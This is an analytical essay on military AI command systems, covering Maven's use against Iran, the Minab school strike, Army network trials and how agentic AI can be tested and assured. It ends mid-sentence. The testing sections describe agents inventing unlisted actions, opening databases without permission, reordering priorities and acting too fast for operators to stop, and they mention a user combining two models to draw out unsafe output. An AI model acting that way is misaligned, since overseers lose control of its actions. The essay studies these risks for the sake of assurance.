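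The simplest remedy is to settle in advance who makes the decision. If only the infantry commander may order the destruction of the bridge, the two plans cannot conflict, although the tanks may get across while the reconnaissance unit tries to make contact. Another remedy is for each unit to send a short message at fixed times, giving its position and next move. Niewood and colleagues imagine "local markets", in which units that can reach each other but not headquarters divide tasks among themselves. The software McDowell and colleagues imagine would go further and infer what an unreachable unit knows, but a wrong guess would be worse than marking the information as unknown.

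When contact returns, the units' separate pictures also have to be merged, and the latest message may describe an older observation. A noon sighting relayed at two o'clock should not overwrite an observation made at one. The software needs both the time of each observation and the time the report arrived, and it should flag orders based on the older picture. No public measurement shows how often separated units with AI tools produce conflicting plans, or how long they take to resolve them.

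### Trials with poor or broken links

The Army has tested its new command network under difficult conditions several times in 2026. At the Ivy Sting 5 exercise, the Army removed satellite and commercial communications and cut a unit's link to higher headquarters. Anduril (2026), which makes the network's core software, says soldiers still shared data locally and completed an electronic-warfare targeting and fires sequence. The Washington Times (2026) reports a similar test in which a rocket artillery company, separated from the rest of its formation, shared data among its own vehicles.

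These successes are useful, but they tested data sharing more than planning. Anduril reports that targeting times fell from hours to minutes in another scenario, which used its software for generating courses of action, but it does not say that the links were down. It gives no error rates and no comparison with a unit using older methods under the same conditions.

In April and May, the Ivy Mass exercise subjected a whole division to interference. Units found that they had to disperse more widely than they were used to, and Major General Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, told Breaking Defense that tactics would have to change along with technology. Some of the interference came from a device that imitates a failed link inside a vehicle, so that nearby civilians keep their telephone service. *Emulating the invisible threat* (Feeney, 2026) says that reports about overcoming interference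 rose from two or three in a typical exercise to hundreds. The rise probably reflects the increase in interference, and the count does not measure how often soldiers succeeded or how good their decisions were.

About 10,000 soldiers used the system in the Mojave Desert in July, at Project Convergence Capstone 6. According to DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’*, they liked its location tracking and some of its AI applications, but they had fairly frequent connection problems, and some applications did not show all the data they needed. Hardware overheated, and soldiers cooled antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. An acquisition official said that forward radios and computers would be harder to supply than the data and software for higher headquarters, so the units most likely to lose their links may be the last to get equipment that helps them cope with the loss. The U.S. Army's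 *Army leaders* (2026) calls the system ready to scale and says the exercise tested decision speed, but gives no figures for decision speed.

Other trials have revealed even less. The U.S. Army's *DIESEL Team advances Technical, Operational experimentation* describes an event in New Mexico, which began in February, where more than 1,000 people tested over 100 technologies with GPS and communications denied or degraded, but it gives no comparative results for AI planning. According to Marine Corps documents, Project Dynamis tests its tools with degraded or denied communications, but Defense One found it hard to learn whether anyone had cut access to the cloud.

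Defense One's *How a former Marine is rewriting the future of battlefield AI* describes a 2026 pilot project in the Pacific that aims to design AI for forward units from the start. Bala Selvam, the chief technical officer of Special Operations Command Pacific, is working on it with Amazon's cloud business. They plan small computing centres for battalions instead of larger ones for divisions, and smaller models that need less power. Commanders would divide each job explicitly between people and AI agents, perhaps giving six of ten tasks to people and four to agents.

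The original design put most of the analysis in the cloud and assumed that units would stay connected until a conflict began. Selvam and his partners later concluded that smaller models could do more of the work locally. This is promising, but the pilot has no published measurements of speed, accuracy or performance after a lost link.

The fifth premise is therefore unproven. It is most plausible for work that software can finish before the links fail, such as drafting branch plans, and for local tasks that need little outside data. It is least plausible for replanning a theatre-wide operation from old or false reports. No public trial compares staff decisions with and without AI, both when links work and when they are cut.

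Selvam's preparations suggest an easy way to start. To find out what his command needed, he made everyone work on whiteboards instead of computers, then returned each tool once somebody could explain what it was for. Organizers of an exercise could move half of the staffs to whiteboards when the link drops, then compare their plans with those of the staffs that kept their software.

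## What use in military operations has shown

Real operations test AI command tools against real enemies, but nobody fights the same war twice, once with the software and once without. Officials and companies also tend to run together four claims, each of which needs more evidence than the one before:

- An armed force has bought the software.
- People use it in their work.
- It speeds up a task.
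- It improves the outcome of operations.

*Poland Purchases Palantir's Maven Software* (Weeks, 2026) reports that Poland's defence ministry signed a contract on 27 November 2026 for five years' access to the Maven Smart System, an American command and targeting platform, for about $300 million. *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) describes the software as meant to support military decisions. The contract shows that a NATO member thinks Maven is worth the money, but how useful it is to Polish officers can't be judged until they have used it.

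### What the Maven Smart System does

Maven grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017, and the data company Palantir is its main contractor. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how someone uses it to plan a strike:

1. Image-recognition programs search satellite pictures and drone video, and draw a yellow box around each possible target.
2. Analysts check the labels.
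3. A user selects a target, and the software ranks the aircraft or weapons that could hit it, taking account of time, distance and fuel.
4. The user orders the strike and watches the result in the same program.

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into its version in 2024. Language models have since been added to answer questions, look for patterns and suggest courses of action.

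Pentagon official James Mazol said in September 2026 that the Maven Smart System had grown from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Mazol linked the growth to the war with Iran, but CSIS gives a figure of more than 20,000 users for May 2025. The number of users therefore grew about 2.5-fold in the eight months before January and roughly doubled in the eight months after, so the war does not seem to have sped up adoption. These figures also don't measure how much each person uses the system, since an officer who looks at the map once a month counts the same as one who plans strikes with it all day.

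There is fairly good evidence that AI speeds up data gathering. The Pentagon's AI chief said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, recalls that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing them. If that is even roughly right, it supports the earlier suspicion that drafting plans accounts for only a small part of staffs' delays.

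The best-known figure on staff size comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. With Maven, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell in the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. However, the smaller cell was tested in exercises rather than in war. Units practised finding targets and getting approval to strike them, and eventually fired live rounds at practice targets. At least 21 software companies helped to develop the system. When changing weather made an algorithm less accurate, soldiers consulted the developers, who improved it, but a unit in combat may not be able to reach them. The comparison is good evidence that software can replace a lot of clerical work, but it does not show that a wartime headquarters could manage with a hundredth of the staff.

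Army leaders hoped units would go further and make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

### The 2026 campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, in what the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said they relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and to help choose weapons. CSIS writes that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as had been possible before. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

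This is strong evidence that AI was used, but only suggestive evidence that it made operations faster. CSIS does not name the earlier campaign behind its tenfold figure, and the number of targets a force can hit also depends on how many aircraft and missiles it has. The side that starts a war can also prepare targets beforehand, so the first day is weak evidence of how fast a staff can replan when the original plan no longer fits events.

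A smaller tool provides better evidence on speed. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told senators in May about a system his staff built at the start of the war. People had needed 20 to 30 minutes to get Top Secret intelligence about Iranian threats to a crew. With AI "bots", nine people converted it to Secret level and delivered it in two to three seconds, according to Seck (2026), in *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*. A drone flying at 200 knots covers about 67 nautical miles in 20 minutes, so under the old method it could have flown into range of a newly found missile battery before its crew received the warning.

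Conley also said that data indicated the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" over 60 days. This is plausible, since an earlier warning can save an aircraft. He did not give the number or explain how his command had estimated it. An estimate would need to show which crews changed course because of a warning and how many of them would otherwise have been hit. By the time of the hearing, Iran had shot down an F-15E and an A-10.

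The figures for Maven itself measure activity. Striking 13,000 targets improved the outcome only if they were the right targets and hitting them reduced Iran's ability to fight. Stanley himself was unsure whether supply chains could sustain the pace of the first 38 days for months or years, which matters because the Pentagon has tended to underestimate how long wars last. At that pace, a 180-day war would involve about 61,600 targets.

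The war also exposed a dependence on one supplier. Central Command reportedly used Anthropic's Claude for intelligence assessments, identifying targets and simulating battles, hours after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using it (Olson, 2026, *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*). The order followed a contract dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, explained that the Pentagon could not simply switch on other models, because integrating one into classified systems takes a lot of work. A command system is less agile if changing its language model takes months.

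### The strike on a school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and cited grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg count of at least 123 children among the dead. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October, so the following account relies on officials and other sources who spoke to journalists.

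The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base. Officers at Central Command set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, The New York Times (2026) reported in March. The information needed to correct them already existed. Commercial satellite pictures from 2018 showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch, and an American analyst noticed the changes in 2019. The analyst recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), which relays American reporting.

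Sources disagree about how far AI was to blame. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* holds people responsible. Reviewers with old information had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared old and new pictures. Officials cited by 凤凰网 list over-reliance on Maven among the causes. Some Central Command staff had expected the software to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. EconoTimes reports that, according to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the site as a target, while retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision.

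These accounts are largely consistent. The bad data came from people and would probably have misled a staff using paper maps too. The software seems to have contributed by leading staff to assume that a check had taken place when no person or machine had done one. That is a form of automation bias, and an officer's final approval does not protect against it if the officer shares the assumption.

Other failures made a human check less likely. Three sources told CNN that officials had received repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that senior officers ignored them (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)). Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, according to Zhang's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (2026). If comparing old and new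 pictures of a site takes an analyst an hour, checking 1,000 targets takes 100 analysts a ten-hour day. Software that finds targets and matches weapons to them speeds up those steps but not this check, which then takes up a larger share of the total time and becomes more tempting to skip.

CSIS says that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without loss of rigour, but nobody has shown that targeting stayed as rigorous when it became faster. Minab does not disprove the claim, because one terrible error among 13,000 targets does not establish the average error rate, and no public figure exists for that rate with or without Maven. Even if only one target file in 1,000 were wrong in the same way, 13,000 strikes would include about 13 such errors.

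Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Using image recognition to compare pictures of the same place over time is sensible, but staff will need to know how often the new check misses something. Otherwise, they may trust it as they earlier trusted a check that did not exist. Central Command could measure how often this happens by running the new check on sites already known to have changed use.

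### Agent Network

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds, according to Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*. It is meant to shorten the time between discovering something and deciding what to do about it. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, notes continuing concerns about the power of such agents and how the military governs them.

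The launch shows that the Pentagon has chosen to build the system. "Within seconds" is a goal, and the Pentagon has published no measurements from operations.

At Minab, an agent of this kind with access to both databases might have found the analyst's 2019 note and attached it to the target file. If it could read only the main database, it would have turned the same old data into a well-organised option more quickly. CJADC2 is meant to solve this problem of access.

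### What auditors say about CJADC2

In February 2024 Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, announced that a "minimum viable capability" for CJADC2 was "real and ready now". She called it extremely reliable but would not say where it was or what it did (Demarest, 2024, *Pentagon achieves ‘minimum viable’ version of CJADC2, Hicks says*). It linked existing applications and data feeds, and officials said combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations around the world, were using it.

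Fourteen months later, GAO found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide CJADC2 spending or track progress towards its goals. The services were pursuing projects largely in isolation, and few people knew what others had learned from experiments. The Pentagon could still have a minimum viable capability, since three headquarters sharing a map quickly and reliably may count as one. But without defined goals, nobody can say whether the department has gone 5 or 50 per cent of the way.

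The auditors also described restrictive classification as a significant obstacle to data sharing. Officials they interviewed knew of nobody working on a solution, and the effort's leaders said the problem was beyond their remit. Yet Conley's small team solved part of this problem at the start of a war by moving threat data from Top Secret to Secret in seconds. GAO had recommended a way to share such lessons across the department, along with a framework and a plan for the main obstacles. All three recommendations were still open in early 2026.

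The Pentagon now treats Maven as a core part of CJADC2. According to CSIS, the department's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management platform, the Joint Fires Network. That commits the department to a widely used product, which is probably better than waiting for a complete design. It does not settle how to tell whether command has improved.

### The Army's new network

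The Army's Next Generation Command and Control programme has a similar gap between spending and evidence. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) puts the funding request for fiscal 2026 at about $3.3 billion. The Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, but it has no schedule for individual units and no estimate of the total cost. The first division costs more than $1 billion. At that price, 11 divisions would cost over $11 billion, excluding the corps, although armoured divisions will probably cost more than airborne ones.

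The Army's own testers reported after an exercise in early 2026 that the communications links were resilient and effective, though "not stressed to the fullest capacity". They left two important subjects for later events: how the network's data and cloud systems interact when communications are degraded, and security, including a review of vulnerabilities and an assessment of how well the system would survive new threats. Because the system joins so many applications, the security review ought to come before large orders.

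The Army has bought the system, and soldiers have used it in exercises. Its maker has reported faster targeting, based on one scenario, but there is no public evidence yet that commanders using it make better decisions.

A simpler programme, the Army's interim upgrade C2 Fix, has a more convincing practical result. It responded to lessons from the war in Ukraine and consists largely of commercial equipment, such as antennas that hang from drones. The Army has given it to three divisions and part of a fourth. An official told GAO that it has succeeded because commanders can set up and take down their command posts quickly without losing communications. This is one official's judgement, and AI contributed little to the gain in agility it describes.

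### China's programme and the value of being faster

US officials say China is pursuing its own version of CJADC2, or a countermeasure to it, called multi-domain precision warfare. It would link command, communications, intelligence and surveillance to coordinate firepower quickly and expose an opponent's weaknesses, according to Demarest's *Pentagon’s CJADC2 milestone is signal to China, officials say* (2024), which draws on the Pentagon's annual report on Chinese military power. This is an American account of Chinese aims, and it does not measure how quickly Chinese headquarters make decisions.

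Without such a measure, a faster American staff does not amount to an advantage. Suppose US forces need 5 minutes to detect a missile launcher, 30 to decide what to do and 10 for a weapon to arrive. If the launcher leaves after 30 minutes, the weapon arrives 15 minutes too late. If software cuts the decision to 5 minutes, the weapon arrives after 20 minutes and hits. But if Chinese software lets the launcher's crew fire and leave after 15 minutes, the weapon misses again, even though the American staff decides six times faster than before.

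The investment may still be worthwhile. A launcher that breaks down and stays in place for 25 minutes would escape under the old process but not the new one. Any time saved is also useful when a deadline doesn't depend on the enemy's speed, as when an aircraft is running out of fuel and its runway has closed. But showing a "decision advantage" over China requires comparing two headquarters, and the public evidence covers only one of them.

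China could also slow its opponent down instead of speeding up its own forces. In the example, if jamming delays the detection report by 15 minutes, the weapon arrives after 35 minutes, and a launcher that leaves after 30 minutes escapes.

### How much these cases resemble a war against A2/AD

Iran offered some resistance of the relevant kind. Conley described the environment as very hostile, and air defences threatened both drones and crewed aircraft. But Iran did not keep American forces out of the region. If it had, they could not have struck 340 targets a day for more than five weeks. A warning prepared in three seconds is also no use to a crew whose radio is jammed, and the published figures on targets and speed come without any account of what happened when links failed.

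The Army's exercises are more realistic about jamming, because organisers deliberately interfere with the network, but the headquarters does not come under missile fire. Among the buyers, Poland may face the most relevant opponent. It borders Russian territory, and its bases and command posts are within range of Russian missiles. But it has only just signed its contract, so it has no experience to report yet.

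Headquarters were also less exposed in the Iran campaign than they would be in a war with Russia. Central Command's main headquarters is in Florida, beyond the reach of Iranian missiles, whereas the air operations centre for a war with Russia is in an unhardened building in Germany. Computing power could be just as vulnerable. Mazol said in September that the Pentagon wants secure data centres in its most important theatres and computers in containers near the front. Congress was still considering the funding.

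## Whether AI command systems can be tested well enough to rely on

The sixth premise in the case for AI is that armed forces can show all this before they rely on the system. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing" when it announced Agent Network, its set of AI agents for battle management. Testing helps a commander only if the results predict how the agents will behave in war, which is unusually hard to establish for agents.

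### Claims, evidence and the argument between them

An assurance case consists of claims about a system, evidence for them, and an argument that the evidence supports the claims. The British nuclear industry formally introduced a version limited to safety in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Developers are supposed to maintain such a case from the first design until they scrap the system.

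Richard and colleagues think the main weakness of assurance cases for agentic AI is an unexamined connection between the evidence and the claim. Suppose a developer claims that a planning tool never sends an aircraft beyond its range, and the evidence is 1,000 test routes over Nevada, all within range. The argument has to explain why those routes are a good guide to flights over the Pacific, with strong headwinds and six-hour-old fuel reports. Without that explanation, the claim and the test results can still look convincing together.

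Long testing does not guarantee that a system is reliable. In 2003 American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) point out in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the Patriot was a narrow system with decades of testing behind it. When its assumptions stopped holding, the operators had no way to question its output.

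### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

Richard and colleagues studied what military testers assume. They extracted 240 practices for testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems from 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO organisations, and interviewed a dozen experts. They then compared the assumptions behind these practices with seven properties of agents. An agent may keep a memory between sessions, change its priorities, connect to new systems, invent actions, choose its own information, vary more with every step, and delegate work to other agents.

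These properties weaken all eight of the assumptions that the researchers identified:

| Group | What testers assume | What an agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort possible behaviour into classes and test a sample of each | Combine its tools into an action nobody listed |
| Specifiability | They know what inputs the system will receive | Choose its own sources |
| Specifiability | The set of connected systems stays the same | Gain new databases, tools or agents after certification |
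| Stability | Repeated runs are independent samples of one behaviour | Let a small early difference change every later step |
| Stability | Results hold until someone declares a change | Behave differently because of what it remembers |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | Reorder priorities during the operation |
| Composability | A part behaves in the whole system as it did alone | Receive its inputs from another agent |
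| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and can stop it in time | Act too quickly or obscurely for that |

Their invented agent that maintains the picture for a group of ships shows how test results can go out of date without anyone noticing. It passes on its own inferences, such as a vessel's course since the last radar contact, as if they were observations. After a week at sea, the agent's behaviour depends on a week of inferences that were not in its memory when testers approved it. But the software version is the same, so the usual procedures don't require a new test. Wiping the memory would restore the tested condition, but the agent would lose the continuity that the navy wanted from it.

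A coordinating agent might ask three others to plan supplies, strikes and reconnaissance. The supply plan might have a battalion staying south of a river until Thursday, while the strike plan has it crossing on Wednesday. Each plan could pass its own test because the conflict appears only when the two are compared. Officers on a human staff might notice it while talking to each other, but the coordinating agent has replaced those conversations.

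A planning agent may also give two staffs different plans for the same problem with the same inputs, even when neither staff has made a mistake. A tester therefore learns little about the agent from grading one plan. To evaluate the agent, the tester needs to know how widely its plans vary.

None of this proves that current tests fail, because Richard and colleagues inferred the problems from descriptions of agents and test methods and did not test any system. They used only public documents, so they could have missed solutions in classified programmes, and testers may have useful informal methods that are unwritten. They chose the interviewees through personal contacts. The study is most useful as a list of questions to ask developers, who might have good answers to some of them.

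Its largest gap is that the researchers identify supervisability as a problem but do not assess it. They say an assessment would require experiments with people and a measured baseline for the software's behaviour. The omission matters because most military proposals rely on an officer to catch the software's errors, and automation bias could lead that officer to miss them.

### What 300 clean trials show

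If a tool completes 300 independent trials without a serious error, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that its true failure rate is below about 1 per cent. A tool with a failure rate of 1 per cent would still have about a 4.9 per cent chance of completing all 300 trials without a serious error (0.99^300).

If a system completes *n* trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. *Physical AI* (2026) gives limits of 13.9 per cent after 20 trials and 5.8 per cent after 50. The Air Force's DASH 2 trial used about 20 problems, so a tool with a perfect score there could still have a true failure rate of about one in seven.

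Whether a serious error rate of 1 per cent is acceptable depends on the job. It would be excellent for drafting tanker routes that a pilot checks before take-off. US forces struck 340 targets a day in Iran, and at that pace it would mean three or four serious errors a day. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a serious error, or 1,500 hours at DASH 2's pace.

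The limit also holds only if the trials are independent. If testers write 30 scenarios and make ten versions of each by changing place names, the tool may treat all ten alike. They would then have only 30 independent results, and the upper limit on the failure rate would be 9.5 per cent. The trials must also resemble actual use. If a tool never fails while its links work but fails 10 per cent of the time under jamming, 300 trials with working links will all succeed. In a war with jamming a fifth of the time, the tool would fail in 2 per cent of cases. An enemy who discovered this would jam the links more often.

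Clean results still have some value. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that tests of a feasible size give good evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones. She also suggests a way to get strong evidence from fewer tests, which is to use tests that good and bad systems handle very differently. Suppose an opposing team could fool a vulnerable planning tool 90 per cent of the time but a sound one only 10 per cent of the time. If the team tries once and fails, the odds that the tool is vulnerable fall to a ninth of what they were. Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 ordinary tests to get equally strong evidence on whether a tool fails once in 1,000 cases or once in 2,000.

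That is a strong reason to spend money on skilled opposing teams. But the 90 and 10 per cent figures are illustrative, so an armed force would have to test its own team on tools already known to be good or bad.

Testers can also estimate the chance that the next trial will produce a new type of failure. A common method divides the number of failure types that occurred exactly once by the number of trials. If 300 trials produce 12 types of failure, six of them only once, the chance is roughly 2 per cent. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper limit for this probability that stays valid however often testers look at the results. The paper checks the method by repeatedly sampling from 4,961 recorded software-engineering sessions. Estimating this probability for a war would be harder, because the enemy can create new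 situations after testing ends.

### Thirteen steps at 97 per cent

At DASH 3, the best tool scored 97 per cent on one of the Air Force's 13 battle-management decisions. If software made all 13 with that reliability, and its errors were independent, it would get every one right about 67 per cent of the time (0.97^13). To get all 13 right 97 per cent of the time, it would need to be about 99.8 per cent reliable on each decision.

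Errors are seldom independent, but dependence does not always make the result worse. Suppose each of 13 steps is right 97 per cent of the time. If a single shared fault, such as a wrong map, causes all the errors at once, the whole sequence succeeds 97 per cent of the time. If the errors never coincide, it succeeds only 61 per cent of the time (100 − 13 × 3).

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that the reliability of language-model agents falls faster as tasks get longer than it would if errors were independent. The paper attributes this to correlation between errors, but correlation alone does not explain it, because errors that cluster together leave more runs with no errors. More likely, later steps are less reliable than earlier ones. If the first step succeeds 97 per cent of the time and reliability drops by half a percentage point at each step after that, a 13-step task succeeds only about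 45 per cent of the time.

A developer also cannot assume that agents' performance declines at the same rate in every kind of work as tasks get longer. According to *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026), agents that control a body in a physical or simulated setting may break down after a few actions, while agents that use websites can handle a similar number of steps.

Checking each step can make the whole sequence much more reliable. If a check catches and corrects 80 per cent of the errors at each step before the next begins, each step becomes 99.4 per cent reliable and all 13 succeed about 92 per cent of the time. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) took this much further by splitting a task into tiny steps and correcting errors along the way. This works when each step is small and software can check its answer, which is true of a fuel calculation but not of the decision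 to treat a vehicle as a target.

Both calculations also assume that the system stays the same. If the developer replaces the language model after 150 of the 300 trials, only the last 150 apply to the new version, and the upper limit doubles to about 2 per cent. An update can improve most steps while damaging one. If the success rate of one step falls from 97 to 80 per cent and the others stay the same, the chance that all 13 succeed drops from 67 to about 56 per cent.

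Testing the whole sequence avoids some of this guesswork and can reveal faults that no part has on its own. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which a malicious user obtained unsafe output 43 per cent of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone. The user was deliberately exploiting the combination, so the result does not predict how often a command system would fail, but it is a good reason to attack the assembled system as well as its parts.

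### Narrower claims

Richard and colleagues conclude that public test methods cannot support a broad claim such as "this agent is safe for command". They propose ten narrower claims, which they think testers could support if the test methods mature.

Three of these concern what the agent may do. The developer limits it to a defined role and conditions, such as proposing tanker routes in one theatre. Testers judge the agent's steps as well as its answer, since it can reach a good plan after opening a database it had no permission to use. Separate software blocks certain actions before they happen, so the agent cannot send a weapons order without an officer's authorisation.

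The idea of defined conditions comes partly from driverless cars, whose developers specify the weather, roads and speeds for which they designed the car. Such limits are harder to rely on in war, because an enemy who learns them has a reason to push the agent outside them. The rules that block actions seem more dependable, since testers do not have to predict everything the agent might try. But these rules have to be written precisely, which is why "no launch without a valid authorisation code" is easy to enforce while "do not expose the main force" is hard.

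Another three claims concern changes in an agent's behaviour. Testers would need to distinguish a real change from ordinary variation, find its cause, and correct it everywhere. Suppose a planning agent solves the same problem 40 times and uses between six and nine tankers. If it uses eight next month, its behaviour has not necessarily changed, but if it uses 12, testers should investigate. To find the cause, they could replay the run with some of the agent's memories removed. If the cause is a false report about a closed airfield, they must delete the report and every summary and plan that other agents derived from it. This may take too long in a battle, because the false report keeps spreading until every copy is deleted.

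The remaining four claims are about groups of agents and require testers to measure how the group differs from its members, observe messages between agents, trace a fault to its origin and detect behaviour that appears only in the group. These claims seem furthest from practical use. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that, for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than the normal variation between runs. Testers will struggle to prove that a new way of organising the agents did no harm if they cannot tell whether it helped.

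### Test results with an expiry date

Some evidence can come only from operational use, because a laboratory cannot reproduce a month of real reports, enemy tricks and accumulated memories. One proposal is to keep a frozen copy of the agent as testers approved it, and regularly give it a sample of the requests the working version receives. A growing difference between their answers would warrant investigation but would not always indicate a fault, because the working agent has information about the operation that the frozen copy lacks.

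Richard and colleagues also want test results to expire and somebody to be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. An approval might cover tanker planning in the Pacific for 90 days, but end sooner if the developer changed the model, another agent joined the system, or the frozen copy disagreed with the working version on more than 5 per cent of requests. A named officer would then decide whether to renew it. The 5 per cent is invented, and nobody has worked out what the real threshold should be. Units will keep losing a useful tool needlessly if it is too low, and the approval will outlast the behaviour that testers examined if it is too high.

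Current US policy makes test results go out of date sooner. The Department of War's January AI strategy (2026) calls for the latest models to reach forces within 30 days of public release. It also lists testing among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law. Thirty days allows a lot of automatic testing, since 300 problems take 15 hours at DASH 2's pace. Trials with trained crews are much harder to fit in, but only they can show whether officers catch a new model's mistakes.

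The Pentagon also has fewer people to oversee testing. GAO (2026) found that staff cuts since May 2025 limit the depth and breadth of oversight by the office responsible for operational testing. The cuts removed nearly 100 civilian posts, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten positions by February. Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon relies on vendors to assess their own products, and they want Congress to fund independent centres that would repeat the tests for every new version.

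The Pentagon's first AI chief suggested in the Air & Space Forces Magazine article *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that specially qualified people could test AI at unit level during a war, instead of always sending it back to a central facility. They could find local problems quickly, but a unit that badly needs the tool is a less independent judge of it.

### Is this standard too high?

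No staff officer has passed 30,000 trials, and if armies required people to prove an error rate of one in 10,000, no one would qualify to plan a war. Human planners at DASH 3 produced valid options only 48 per cent of the time, and armies do not rerun their tests whenever a new colonel joins a headquarters.

Pfaff (2026), of the US Army War College, makes the more basic objection in *From Reliability to Fit* that reliability is a sensible standard for recognising a vehicle, where somebody can check the answer, but not for planning, where there is no such answer. A plan may fail and still have been the best one available, or succeed because the enemy made a mistake. Pfaff would judge people and software together, much as soldiers already judge a combat unit. The test would be whether the people and software together understand their surroundings well enough to act and improve over repeated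 decisions.

He is right about plans as a whole, but much of a plan consists of facts that someone can check, such as whether a tanker has enough fuel or whether a building is still part of a naval base. The strike on the school at Minab shows the harm that getting such a fact wrong can do. Pfaff compares a successful command system to a predator, which needs to catch only enough prey to survive. The comparison suits a staff making many small, recoverable decisions, but not decisions where one failure could start a nuclear war.

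People also have an advantage that test scores don't measure, because armies have centuries of experience with tired, overconfident and frightened officers and have built staffs in which colleagues can challenge them. Armies know far less about how language models fail, and every headquarters may be using the same model, so one flaw could affect them all. This justifies testing software more than a single new officer, but not requiring it to be perfect.

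Delaying a system to test it also carries risks. The Department of War holds that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Suppose a warning tool would save one aircraft a month, so a three-month test would mean losing three aircraft. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the tool has a hidden fault that would eventually destroy 50 aircraft, and the test has an even chance of finding it, the test would save 2.5 aircraft on average, so it would be better to field the tool now. If the chance of a fault is 20 per cent, the test would save five aircraft on average and be worth the delay.

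The answer depends on numbers that people usually have to guess before the test, and on whether there is a war. In peacetime, a force may lose no aircraft by waiting three months. The strategy's instruction that officials weigh risks "as if we were at war" therefore overstates the harm of waiting unless a war begins during the test. A force can also usually adopt the tool in part, for example by using it to warn crews while continuing to test it for choosing targets.

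The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* warns that treating AI as a subject for more research will hold back uses such as writing contracts and predicting aircraft maintenance. This is a good argument for adopting those tools quickly, but it offers little guidance on how long to test a tool that recommends strikes, because a bad contract draft is easier to correct than a mistaken strike.

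### A trial that would measure agility

A fair test compares how well a headquarters performs with the software and how well it would have performed without it. The software can turn out to be worse. Kane and Chaudhry report that in tests by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time as of 2024, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. They add that nobody outside the programme can say whether the gap has since closed.

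The comparison also has to separate the effect of AI from that of the cleaned-up data that usually come with it. A decisive trial would therefore test headquarters with three sets of equipment: their existing tools, the same tools with clean and searchable data, and the clean data plus AI. It would keep the blind grading proposed for a follow-up to DASH but compare whole battles, because a good plan is useless if it reaches units too late.

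It could work like this:

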